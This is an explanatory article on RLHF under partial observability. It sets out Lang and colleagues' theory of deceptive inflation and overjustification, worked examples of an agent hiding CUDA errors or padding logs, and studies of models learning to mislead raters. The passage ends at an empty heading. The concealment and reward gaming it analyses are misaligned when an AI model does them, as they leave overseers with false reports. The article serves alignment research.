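# Can better human feedback or more careful raters fix RLHF when raters see only part of what an AI does?

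## How training on what raters see rewards appearances

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits goals that people can recognise but would struggle to write down as a formula, such as a clean backflip or a helpful answer. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described it as the central method developers used at the time to fine-tune large language models, including GPT-4 and Claude. Raters, the people who make these judgements, do not always see everything the AI does. When they do not, training favours whatever looks good to them, which may differ from what is good.

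This problem appeared as early as 2017, when researchers at OpenAI, working with DeepMind, trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Raters watched two-dimensional video of a three-dimensional scene and picked the clips that looked more like grasping. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand ended up between the camera and the ball, where it only seemed to be holding the ball. Raters could not tell the difference from that angle. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could estimate depth. Whether a similar fix exists for an AI whose work is much harder to watch depends on what goes wrong in training, which the mathematics of RLHF describes fairly precisely.

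### From comparisons to a trained policy

An AI acts according to a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. Each state has a reward, which represents how much the rater cares about it, and the rewards along a trajectory add up to its true return, G. Training should increase J, the average of G over the trajectories that a policy produces. However, people usually can't write G down, and the only evidence of it is what the rater prefers.

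*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the procedure that later work took as standard. The policy acts in its environment, and a program cuts short segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a rater in pairs, as video clips one or two seconds long. The rater marks one clip as better, marks the two as equally good, or declines to compare them. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices by assigning rewards so that, as far as possible, the preferred clip in each pair has the higher total. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible. The new policy produces new clips, and the cycle repeats. With a language model, the rater typically compares two conversations or answers instead of two clips, and the rest is the same.

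The method takes little human time because the reward model stands in for the rater during almost all of the training. OpenAI's simulated robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a rater less than an hour, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience. But the reward model also generalises any error in the comparisons, and the policy then has many hours to find behaviour that earns reward because of the error.

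To work back from choices to rewards, researchers need an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model, or Boltzmann rationality. For two trajectories τ and τ′,

P(rater prefers τ to τ′) = σ(β · [G(τ) − G(τ′)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the positive constant β sets how strongly the rater's choice depends on the difference in return. If two trajectories have equal returns, the rater is equally likely to pick either. With β at 1, the rater picks the better trajectory about 88% of the time when the returns differ by 2, and about 99% of the time when they differ by 5. A rater who follows the formula therefore makes mistakes mostly when the returns are close and the choice matters little. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random,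 since people also make mistakes on easy comparisons.

If raters see whole trajectories, choose in this way, and supply unlimited comparisons, the frequencies of their choices reveal the choice probabilities. Because σ is invertible, each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. Developers can choose one trajectory as a reference point and calculate the return of every other trajectory relative to it, which gives them G up to an additive constant. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the feedback determines the optimal policy, even though it may not determine how the reward is distributed over individual states. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) takes this result from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues and drops one of its assumptions, that the rater sees everything.

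### What training maximises when the rater sees less

In Lang and colleagues' model, the AI observes its full environment, but the rater sees only O(τ), the output of an observation function O applied to the trajectory τ. This output might be a camera image, a log file or a final answer. Observability is partial when different trajectories could have produced the same observation. They give the example of ChatGPT, whose users could rate an answer with a thumbs up or down without having seen the web pages the model had used.

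A rater in this position has to guess what happened. Write B(τ | o) for the probability that the rater gives to trajectory τ after seeing observation o; the whole collection of these probabilities is a belief model. The rater still cares about what really happened and not about the log as such, and so values an observation at the average true return of the trajectories that might lie behind it. This gives every trajectory an apparent return,

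G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) · G(τ′), with the sum running over all trajectories τ′.

The average of G_obs under a policy π is J_obs(π).

It takes only a few lines to show that ordinary RLHF maximises J_obs. The rater's choices follow the same sigmoid as before, but with apparent returns in it: the rater prefers τ to τ′ with probability σ(β · [G_obs(τ) − G_obs(τ′)]). The learning algorithm rests on the older formula, which presupposes full observation, and looks for some return function G̃ such that σ(β · [G̃(τ) − G̃(τ′)]) matches the choices. Inverting σ on both sides leaves

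G̃(τ) − G̃(τ′) = G_obs(τ) − G_obs(τ′).

The algorithm thus recovers G_obs, up to a constant, instead of the G its designers wanted, and policy training then maximises J_obs. The reward model already fits its data perfectly, so more data of the same kind would not correct this. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their argument requires that the trajectory determine the observation without noise, and that the reward model be free to score a trajectory as a whole instead of adding up scores for single states.

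Both objectives can be rearranged into weighted sums of trajectory returns. J weights each return by the probability that the trajectory happens, while J_obs weights it by the average probability that the rater assigns to its having happened. Training on J_obs therefore makes raters more likely to believe that good trajectories happened, but it makes those trajectories more likely only to the extent that raters' beliefs are accurate.

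Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J in the special case where the rater knows the AI's exact policy and, as a perfect Bayesian, updates probabilities correctly on all the evidence. Such a rater would know how often this particular AI leaves an empty log because it has hidden something, and would discount empty logs by the right amount. The researchers regard this case as unrealistic. The rater would also have to revise these beliefs every time training changed the policy, because a way of reading logs that was accurate at the start of training can be badly wrong by the end.

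### Two software installations

Lang and colleagues built two small examples to isolate the effect. In both, an AI agent types commands into a user's terminal, the output goes into a log file, and the rater sees only the log.

The agent in the first example installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card. It can then stop, install CUDA (Nvidia's software for running computations on the card) normally, or install CUDA with `2>/dev/null` appended to the command, which discards error messages. A successful installation leaves the same confirmation in the log either way, but a failure appears in the log only if the agent runs the installation normally. If the log confirms the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. The rater assigns probability p_hide to the second explanation. The actual probability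 that an attempted installation succeeds is p. The true return is 1 for the drivers alone, 11 for the drivers with CUDA, and −4 for the drivers with a CUDA failure that appears in the log. Hiding the failure lowers the return by a further r, which expresses how much the rater minds concealment.

In the second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default command logs only errors, so a successful install adds nothing to the log. The agent can add the option `--verbose`, which prints a long report that the rater would rather not see and again carries a penalty of r. If the log shows that Python was installed and nothing more, the rater cannot tell whether the agent installed NumPy with the default command or never tried. The rater assigns probability p_default to the first possibility. Successfully installing NumPy with the default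 command adds 5 to the return, and a failed attempt subtracts 1.

The table gives figures for both examples at settings that Lang and colleagues used in experiments. Both examples use p = 0.5 and r = 1, with p_hide = 0.5 in the first and p_default = 0.1 in the second. The NumPy figures are relative to the value of having Python alone.

| What the agent does | True return on average (J) | Apparent return on average (J_obs) |
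|---|---|---|
| Drivers, then stop | 1 | −2 |
| Drivers, then CUDA with errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Drivers, then CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |
| Python, then stop | 0 | 0.5 |
| Python, then NumPy with default logging | 2 | −0.25 |
| Python, then NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For CUDA, the rater would be best served if the agent logged installation errors. Hiding them lowers the true return by half a point but makes it look a full point higher to the rater, who considers a harmless explanation 50% likely when the log has no message about CUDA. For NumPy, the quiet installation is best, but this rater thinks a silent log is 90% likely to mean that the installation was skipped, so the agent gets better ratings by printing an unwanted report.

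When Lang and colleagues ran standard RLHF at these settings, all ten training runs produced the policy with the highest J_obs, which hides errors in the first example and uses verbose logging in the second. A simulated rater supplied choice probabilities directly from the formula, so the runs confirm the derivation in a setting built to match it. They don't measure how often real raters hold beliefs that would lead training to reward concealment. At other values of p_hide and p_default, training can favor other actions.

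### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The two examples go wrong in opposite directions. To describe this, Lang and colleagues split the rater's error on a trajectory into two parts:

overestimation error: E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))

underestimation error: E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

At most one of them is above zero for any given trajectory. Their averages under a policy π are Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Both averages can be above zero for the same policy, since raters may overrate some of its trajectories and underrate others.

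Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation by comparing a policy π with a reference policy, which they take to be the truly optimal one. The policy π shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more on average, as measured by Ē⁺(π), and its apparent return, J_obs(π), is also higher. Hiding the CUDA errors fits the definition, with an average overestimation of 1.5 against 0 for honest logging and an apparent return of 4.5 against 3.5. The word "deceptive" doesn't imply intention here, because both conditions concern averages over trajectories, and an AI can meet them without representing the rater or aiming to fool anyone.

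Overjustification has the mirror-image definition, in which the average underestimation Ē⁻(π) and the true return J(π) are both lower than the reference policy's. The AI gives up real value to keep raters from underrating it. Verbose logging lowers the average underestimation from 2.25 to 0 and the true return from 2 to 1.5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. Spending fifteen minutes on last week's work would leave time to plan the next steps. A student who spends the whole hour on it informs the adviser better but leaves no time to plan. The definition requires a loss of true return because informing a rater is otherwise desirable.

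Their central result, Theorem 4.5, connects these definitions to training. It assumes that the trajectory fully determines the observation and that raters choose by the sigmoid formula based on their beliefs. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and training that finds the best policy for the learned reward model. Let π_true be a policy that maximises J but not J_obs, and π_obs one that maximises J_obs but not J. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to π_true.

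The proof is short. On every trajectory E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, as one can check by asking which of the two returns is larger. Averaging over the trajectories of any policy π gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

By assumption J_obs(π_obs) > J_obs(π_true) and J(π_true) > J(π_obs). Adding these inequalities and collecting the terms for each policy gives

[J_obs(π_obs) − J(π_obs)] − [J_obs(π_true) − J(π_true)] > 0.

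Replacing each bracket by the corresponding difference of errors, and regrouping, turns this into

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π_true)] + [Ē⁻(π_true) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0.

The two brackets have a positive sum, so at least one of them is positive. If the first is positive, raters overestimate π_obs more than π_true. Since π_obs has the higher apparent return, this is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, raters underestimate π_obs less than π_true. Since π_obs has the lower true return, this is overjustification.

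*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the point in terms of the evaluation error, J_obs − J. A worse policy can be rated higher only if its evaluation error exceeds the better policy's by more than the true return it loses. In the CUDA example, the loss is 0.5 and the evaluation error rises by 1.5.

The theorem does not show that every AI trained on partial observations will go wrong, because the same policy may be best by both measures, in which case the theorem does not apply. Where it does apply, the damage may still be trivial. The theorem also assumes perfect optimisation on unlimited data, and real training stops short of that. However, Lang and colleagues consider their model of the rater optimistic, because it assumes people compute expected values over everything that might have happened, and they expect practical problems to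 be at least as bad.

"Overjustification" also covers more than showing off. In another of the paper's examples, the AI can take four actions, a, b, c and d. To the rater, a looks the same as b, and c looks the same as d. Action a is the best and b is disastrous, while c and d lie in between, and d sometimes turns into b. A rater who has no idea which action the AI took will mark a down because it might have been b. Training then settles on c, which is better than it looks but worse than a. This meets the definition of overjustification even though the AI hid nothing and didn't show off, because it passed over the best action when the rater could mistake it for the worst.

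### Why raters err

Raters may misjudge behaviour because developers didn't show them the decisive fact, because they lacked the time or patience to find it, or because they lacked the skill to judge what they read. Casper and colleagues treat missing information and haste as problems that better methods could address within RLHF. They treat tasks that people cannot judge well as a fundamental limit that calls for something besides RLHF, though they describe the boundary between the two categories as soft. For the limit they cite, among other evidence, a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which raters with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model.

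Casper and colleagues point out that limits on raters' time, attention or care amount in effect to partial observability, even when the full record is available. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* similarly describes the evaluators of AI agents as people who may lack the time and capacity to assess a whole trajectory. Haste matters less when the errors it causes are random, because random errors average out over many comparisons. The 10% allowance that Christiano and colleagues made was for errors of this kind. But if a rater always stops reading after the first page of the log, everything after that page is effectively invisible, and a policy can gain by putting its failures there.

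The formal model helps separate these causes. The observation function O covers what the developers show the rater and how much of it the rater reads, while the belief B covers the rater's skill. The only condition Theorem 4.5 places on B is that its probabilities add up to 1, so the theorem applies equally to a rater who sees the entire trajectory but misunderstands it. The incentive to look good is therefore the same in all these cases, but the remedies differ because some change O and others change B.

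A remedy for one cause can therefore be useless against another. The raters of the robot hand needed depth cues, which neither slower playback of the same clips nor training in robotics would have given them. For a rater facing a log of several thousand lines, extra material would make the task harder, while more time or a reliable guide to the important lines would help. A rater who overlooks a security hole in a program can already see the whole program and needs to know what such holes look like. In the CUDA example, the error message never reached the log, so an expert administrator with plenty of time would find as little there as a hurried novice. The expert might well interpret the missing message differently, though, which amounts to a change in p_hide.

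## More careful, more skilled or more suspicious raters

When raters approve work that they should reject, developers can try to improve the raters by recruiting people who know the subject, giving them more time and paying them for accuracy. These measures help if the rater can see the decisive evidence. For cases in which that evidence is missing, developers can also tell raters to distrust whatever they cannot confirm.

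### Experienced raters under time limits

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how accurately people judge a language model's output before and after RLHF. The study used two models that were small even for 2024. Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension data set with texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises averaging 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

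The researchers chose their raters carefully. For the reading task, they hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35 after a trial round that removed people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering with Python experience, and kept 10. Raters earned $3 for a correct reading judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For a programming judgement, they earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they had been. They had three minutes per reading question, with the passage on the screen, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own test cases. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

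Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One reward model learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. The other learned from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

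| Task and training reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

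The share of correct outputs barely increased in any of the three cases. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. Wen and colleagues computed it on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In the first row, raters did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

These rates are a special case of the errors defined earlier. If a correct output has a true return of 1 and a wrong one has 0, and a rater's approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, then Ē⁺ is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, and Ē⁻ is the share that are right but rejected. The difference between these shares is the approval rate minus the rate of correct outputs, since Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J. If approval rises while correctness stays flat, raters must be accepting more wrong outputs, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. In the programming task,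 approval and the error rate each rose by about 14 points, so nearly all of the additional mistakes were wrong programs that raters accepted. In the first reading case, the error rate rose by almost 16 points and approval by only 6, so raters must also have rejected more right answers. Greater suspicion would have prevented some of the false approvals there, but it would also have caused even more false rejections.

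Lack of effort does not explain the results. Raters in the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540 before RLHF) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading cases and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible people do not account for the change.

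The raters' explanations suggest what RLHF changed. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as defending answer A at the start and answer B at the end. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing, and raters accepted more wrong answers with full confidence. After RLHF, the programming model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. This made them hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one case, the rater accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but rejected the original model's program, which passed 58.3%. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads the model's internal activations, and it did little better than guessing.

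However, the raters had little time. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so a rater who had to judge an argument in that time would have left much of the passage unread. The time limits therefore reduced what raters observed. The correct answers in QuALITY come from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, which suggests that more time would help. But Wen and colleagues did not test untimed raters on their models' arguments or compare raters of different ability. The untimed raters in the 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues still overlooked many errors, so more time alone may not be enough.

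Wen and colleagues also ran the training with the reading model rewarded only for right answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. This time correctness improved, raters' approval rose slightly or fell, and their false positive rate rose much less than before. For the programming task, this reward is equivalent to having a rater who runs all 34 tests on every program and never makes a mistake. Such a rater would remove most of the incentive to mislead, at least where a complete set of tests exists. The experiment does not show how close real people could come to that standard with more time or training.

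### What the training reward could check

The raters who fell for the trained models' errors had not supplied the training signal, so it is harder to say what better raters would have changed. The reading model's more specialised reward came from people in a study by Khan and colleagues (2024) who were told to do their best without a time limit, and the trained model still became more misleading. This is only weak evidence against giving raters more time, because the inputs that Wen and colleagues list for this reward model are the question, the answer options, the chosen answer and the argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model cannot distinguish a real quotation from an invented one and has to score an argument largely by how it sounds, however carefully the original raters worked.

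The programming reward came from two easy tests rather than human judgements. Wen and colleagues chose them because the raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This was a reasonable imitation of hurried raters. The correlation between the two-test reward and the raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another and 0.49 between the raters and the full set of tests. But a program could receive full reward while failing almost everything the two tests did not cover.

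Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went further in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. After reviewing the code, they concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the intended task. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the LessWrong version of their critique, they say they don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

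The rise of 18 to 24 points in the false positive rate is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. One corrected experiment out of three doesn't show that the effect is absent elsewhere, but it does mean the original numbers can't be assumed to be typical. The study is better evidence about raters than about RLHF. Its models had learned to satisfy a weak signal, whether because of a bug or a design choice. Selected, paid and experienced raters then made more mistakes in judging them, despite spending at least as much time.

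A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), examined what models write rather than how often raters err. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On a set of tests called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. On a second set, about political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1% and the other two by about 4% each. These results fit the concern that training can make answers both more pleasing and less honest, but they don't show how many of these answers a more careful rater would have caught.

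### How suspicion changes the CUDA installation

Raters who cannot see an error can still choose to be more suspicious of logs with gaps. In Lang and colleagues' CUDA example, this means raising p_hide, the rater's probability that a log without CUDA conceals a failure.

The rewards show how much suspicion is necessary. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1 and a hidden failure −4 − r, where r is the penalty for concealment, so a log with no mention of CUDA has an apparent return of

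(1 − p_hide) · 1 + p_hide · (−4 − r) = 1 − p_hide · (5 + r).

A failure that appears in the log scores −4. Suppressing errors makes no difference to a successful installation, so the choice between hiding and logging depends only on what happens after a failure. Hiding pays if 1 − p_hide · (5 + r) is greater than −4, that is, if

p_hide < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the rater must be more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure before honest logging scores better. This threshold falls to 50% when r = 5 and 20% when r = 20, so raters who mind concealment more don't need to suspect it as strongly. Lang and colleagues varied r and the rater's level of suspicion in simulated training with p = 0.5, and the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

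When p is 0.5, logging errors is the best policy, and a sufficiently suspicious rater leads the agent to it. But this depends on the installation being worth attempting. An attempt with normal logging has an average return of 11p − 4(1 − p), or 15p − 4, which is more than the 1 point for stopping only if p is above one third. Below that, the agent should install the drivers and leave CUDA alone. The next table gives the returns for p = 0.1 and r = 1, with a moderately suspicious rater and a very suspicious one.

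| What the agent does | True return on average | Apparent return, p_hide = 0.5 | Apparent return, p_hide = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, then stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Drivers, then CUDA with errors logged | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Drivers, then CUDA with errors hidden | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.86 |

The moderately suspicious rater rewards hiding errors, the worst of the three options. The very suspicious rater rewards an installation that fails nine times out of ten, because the visible failures prove that the agent isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues' training runs with p_hide at 0.9 produced this second result, which counts as overjustification and is 3.5 points worse than stopping. The added suspicion still helps a little, since logged failures are less harmful than hidden ones.

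No value of p_hide makes the agent stop after installing the drivers. If it stops, the log has no mention of CUDA. If it tries to install CUDA and hides any errors, the log either looks the same or shows a success worth 11 points. Hiding errors therefore scores p · (10 + p_hide · (5 + r)) more than stopping, which is positive whenever the installation has any chance of success. A more suspicious rater increases this difference, because an agent that stops always leaves a log without CUDA, while an agent that hides errors leaves one only when the installation fails, and so loses less from the rater's distrust of such logs.

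### Why no level of trust works for NumPy

In the NumPy example, p_default is the rater's probability that a silent log means a quiet success rather than a skipped installation. A quiet success is worth 5, a visible error −1 and skipping 0, so a silent log has an apparent return of 5 · p_default.

An agent that skips the installation always gets this score. An agent that installs NumPy with default logging gets it only when the installation succeeds, with probability p, and otherwise gets −1. The difference between the two is

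5 · p_default − [p · 5 · p_default − (1 − p)] = (1 − p) · (5 · p_default + 1).

This is greater than zero for every value of p_default, unless installation never fails. Default logging is the best policy, but skipping the installation looks better to the rater, however the rater interprets a silent log. A silent log scores at least 0 and a visible error scores −1, so if installation can fail, attempting it can only lower the agent's average score.

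The remaining option is verbose logging, whose true and apparent returns are both p · (6 − r) − 1. At p = 0.5 and r = 1, both are 1.5, and the choice is as follows.

| What the agent does | True return on average | Apparent return, p_default = 0.2 | Apparent return, p_default = 0.5 | Apparent return, p_default = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, then stop | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Python, then NumPy with default logging | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
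| Python, then NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The formula predicts that training will switch from verbose logging to skipping the installation when p_default passes 0.3. A suspicious rater therefore gets a log they would rather not read, a trusting rater gets no NumPy, and neither gets the quiet installation. Lang and colleagues' training runs largely matched this prediction, except at four settings where the agent chose verbose logging although the formula favoured skipping. Suspicion is again the smaller mistake, losing half a point rather than the two points lost through trust.

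Suspicious raters penalize every policy that produces an ambiguous observation. When the CUDA installation is worth attempting, the best policy avoids the penalty because normal logging records both successes and failures. When the installation should be skipped, the best policy is penalized every time. The quiet NumPy installation is penalized every time it succeeds. Suspicious raters are most useful where good work leaves evidence that bad work cannot imitate, and where producing that evidence has few drawbacks. If the drawbacks are large, raters who demand the evidence will get them along with it.

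This is why even an expert has trouble setting the right level of trust. Someone who knows Nvidia's software well can estimate how often the installation fails. But to estimate p_hide, they would also need to know how often this particular agent conceals its failures.

### When different outcomes look identical

So far the raters have scored logs by estimating what actually happened. A strict checklist or a rule learned from past mistakes wouldn't help them distinguish two outcomes that produce the same observation. Any score based on the observation alone is the same for both, even if one outcome is excellent and the other is a disaster. The reward model may have access to the full trajectory, but the raters' comparisons don't train it to score the two outcomes differently.

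Lang and colleagues turn this objection into an example in which no way of scoring leads to the best policy. The agent has three actions. The best one usually produces an outcome that looks the same to the rater as the outcome of the second, an inferior imitation. With a small probability ε, it goes wrong and produces the outcome of the third action, which looks different. For example, the three actions could be a careful repair that occasionally ends in a visible breakage, a cosmetic repair that never does, and breaking the thing outright.

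Let s be the score for an apparently sound repair and t the score for a visible breakage. Then the three actions earn, on average,

careful repair: (1 − ε) · s + ε · t

cosmetic repair: s

breaking it: t

The careful repair's score is a weighted average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. Training selects the cosmetic repair if s is greater than t, and breakage if t is greater than s. If they are equal, all three actions score the same, so training does not favor the careful one.

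For this argument, Lang and colleagues assume only that the rater's probability of preferring one observation to another and the probability of the opposite choice add up to 1. They don't assume that the rater estimates expected returns, chooses according to the sigmoid formula applied to those returns, or is honest. More expertise and more pay would change s and t, but no values of s and t solve the problem.

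The installation examples are somewhat less severe. In the NumPy example, the rater could get the quiet installation by scoring a visible error above a silent log and a silent log above a verbose success. Default logging would then have the highest average score of the three options. But the rater wants the reverse of the first rating, since a silent log might mean the installation succeeded. An agent that could make installations fail on purpose would soon learn to do it. The rater would also have to score a log without CUDA above one that confirms it to make the agent stop after the drivers when CUDA rarely installs. To choose the right false ratings, a rater would already need to know the best policy, and could simply tell the agent what to do.

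Identical observations matter only if they affect the choice of policy. Two trajectories that look alike do no harm if they have the same value, as with the two kinds of successful CUDA installation. Training can also find a good policy even though the rater misreads individual episodes, if that policy produces the better-looking observations more often than other policies do.

### A rater who knows the policy

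The exception, mentioned earlier, is a perfect Bayesian rater who knows the environment and the AI's exact policy. A short calculation shows why this rater's feedback gives the correct average. Let P(τ) be the probability that trajectory τ happens under the policy, and P(o) the probability of observation o. The rater's belief after seeing o is then the true conditional probability P(τ | o), and averaging it over observations gives

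Σ P(o) · P(τ | o) = P(τ), with the sum running over all observations o.

On average, then, the rater assigns each trajectory the same probability as its actual probability of occurring. Weighting the returns by these probabilities gives J_obs = J. The rater can still misjudge a particular episode, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel on average, so Ē⁺ = Ē⁻.

In the NumPy example, this rater can score identical logs differently because they know the agent's policy. If they know that the agent always uses default logging, a silent log must mean a successful installation and is worth 5. If they know that the agent always skips NumPy, the same log is worth 0. The three policies then receive their true averages of 2, 1.5 and 0, so they are ranked correctly. Lang and colleagues point out that such a rater wouldn't need any observations, since anyone who knows the policy and the environment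 this well could calculate the policy's average return directly. In practice, people collect feedback because they can't do that calculation.

Even a rater who reasons perfectly can reward the wrong behavior without knowing the agent's policy exactly. Lang and colleagues give an example in which the rater is an ideal Bayesian with only a general expectation about what the agent might do. Each episode starts at random in a bad, good or neutral state, and the rater can't tell the bad state from the good one. From the bad state, the agent can go straight to the neutral state or pass through the good state first. Suppose the bad state is worth −3, the good state 1 and the neutral state 0, with no discounting. Passing through the good state gives a return of −2, but the extra step reveals to the rater that the episode started in the bad state. Going straight to the neutral state gives −3, but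 the rater can't tell whether the episode started in the bad state or the good one. If the rater considers both equally likely, they score it at −1. Training therefore teaches the agent to give up a point of return to hide a bad start. With the rewards reversed, the agent can learn to give up value to reveal a good start.

Even if a rater knew the policy exactly, that knowledge would go out of date. A fitted reward model has a single score for a silent log, which reflects what silence meant under the policy the rater judged. Training then moves the policy toward whatever earns the most under that score, which may be a policy under which silence means something else. The table below shows what would happen with the rewards from the two installation examples if the rater updated perfectly after each round and the developers refitted the reward model. It uses r = 1, with p = 0.1 for CUDA and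 p = 0.5 for NumPy, and assumes that the reward model scores all unambiguous logs correctly.

| Policy the rater judges | True return | Score for a silent log | Policy that training then finds | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, then stop | 1 | 1 | CUDA with errors hidden | −3.4 |
| CUDA with errors hidden | −3.4 | −5 | CUDA with errors logged | −2.5 |
| NumPy with default logging | 2 | 5 | Skip NumPy | 0 |
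| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0 | NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 |

Both agents start with the best policy and a rater who judges it perfectly. In the CUDA example, the rater correctly gives 1 point to a log that doesn't mention CUDA, since the agent always stops after installing the drivers. But an agent that attempts the CUDA installation and hides its failures would get 1 point when it fails and 11 when it succeeds, for an average of 2. Training moves to that policy, which is the worst of the three. When the rater learns of the change and lowers the score for such logs to −5, training moves on to logging the errors. In the NumPy example, the rater has good reason to trust silent logs at first, so the agent can score higher by skipping the work. The rater then stops trusting silent logs, and training moves to verbose reports.

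After that, neither agent produces the ambiguous log, so the rater sees no new cases that might restore its trust in that log. If the reward model keeps its last score for silence, the agents' policies stay the same. If the rater becomes more trusting again, the agent may go back to hiding errors or skipping NumPy, but it won't return to the best policy, because that policy scores below one of the others at every level of trust. The original procedure of Christiano and colleagues collects new comparisons as the policy changes, which shortens the time that a rater's outdated beliefs can do damage, but in these examples repeating the cycle never returns the agents to their starting policies.

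## Showing raters more and asking them for richer feedback

Both installation examples go wrong because a silent log can mean two things. Developers can change the feedback they collect instead of changing how raters interpret that log. They can ask for more than a preference between two answers, such as a score, a written comment, marked passages or a rating for every step. Or they can show raters more, such as the commands the agent typed, a test of whether the software works, or what happened to the user a week later. Either change could be called "better feedback", but only showing raters more adds evidence about what the AI did.

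### What a richer answer can reveal

If two outcomes look identical to a rater, a detailed review can't distinguish them any better than a thumbs up can. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that feedback based only on an observation carries no more information about the trajectory than the observation does. This holds for every feedback format and for any number of raters who see the same thing. In the CUDA example, a rater who graded every line of the log still couldn't grade the error that the agent discarded, because the log doesn't show it.

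A richer answer can reveal what the rater believes, though. Suppose a rater gives −2 to a log that doesn't mention CUDA. This score equals 1 − p_hide · (5 + r). A −2 fits a rater who thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely and minds concealment slightly (r = 1), but also one who thinks it is 30% likely and minds concealment much more (r = 5). If the rater adds that a hidden failure is about 50% likely, developers can work out that r is 1, and that this rater values a hidden failure at −5 and stopping after the drivers at 1.

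Those two values could repair the reward if the developers also kept a record of the agent's commands. They would use that record, which the rater never saw, to score each silent log as −5 or 1. The facts would still come from the record, not the comment. The method also needs a rater who thinks of hidden errors unprompted and whose comments are as easy to turn into numbers as this one.

Raters can also say when they can't tell what happened. This helps developers decide which cases to examine more closely, though it doesn't settle them.

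### Evidence that separates the outcomes

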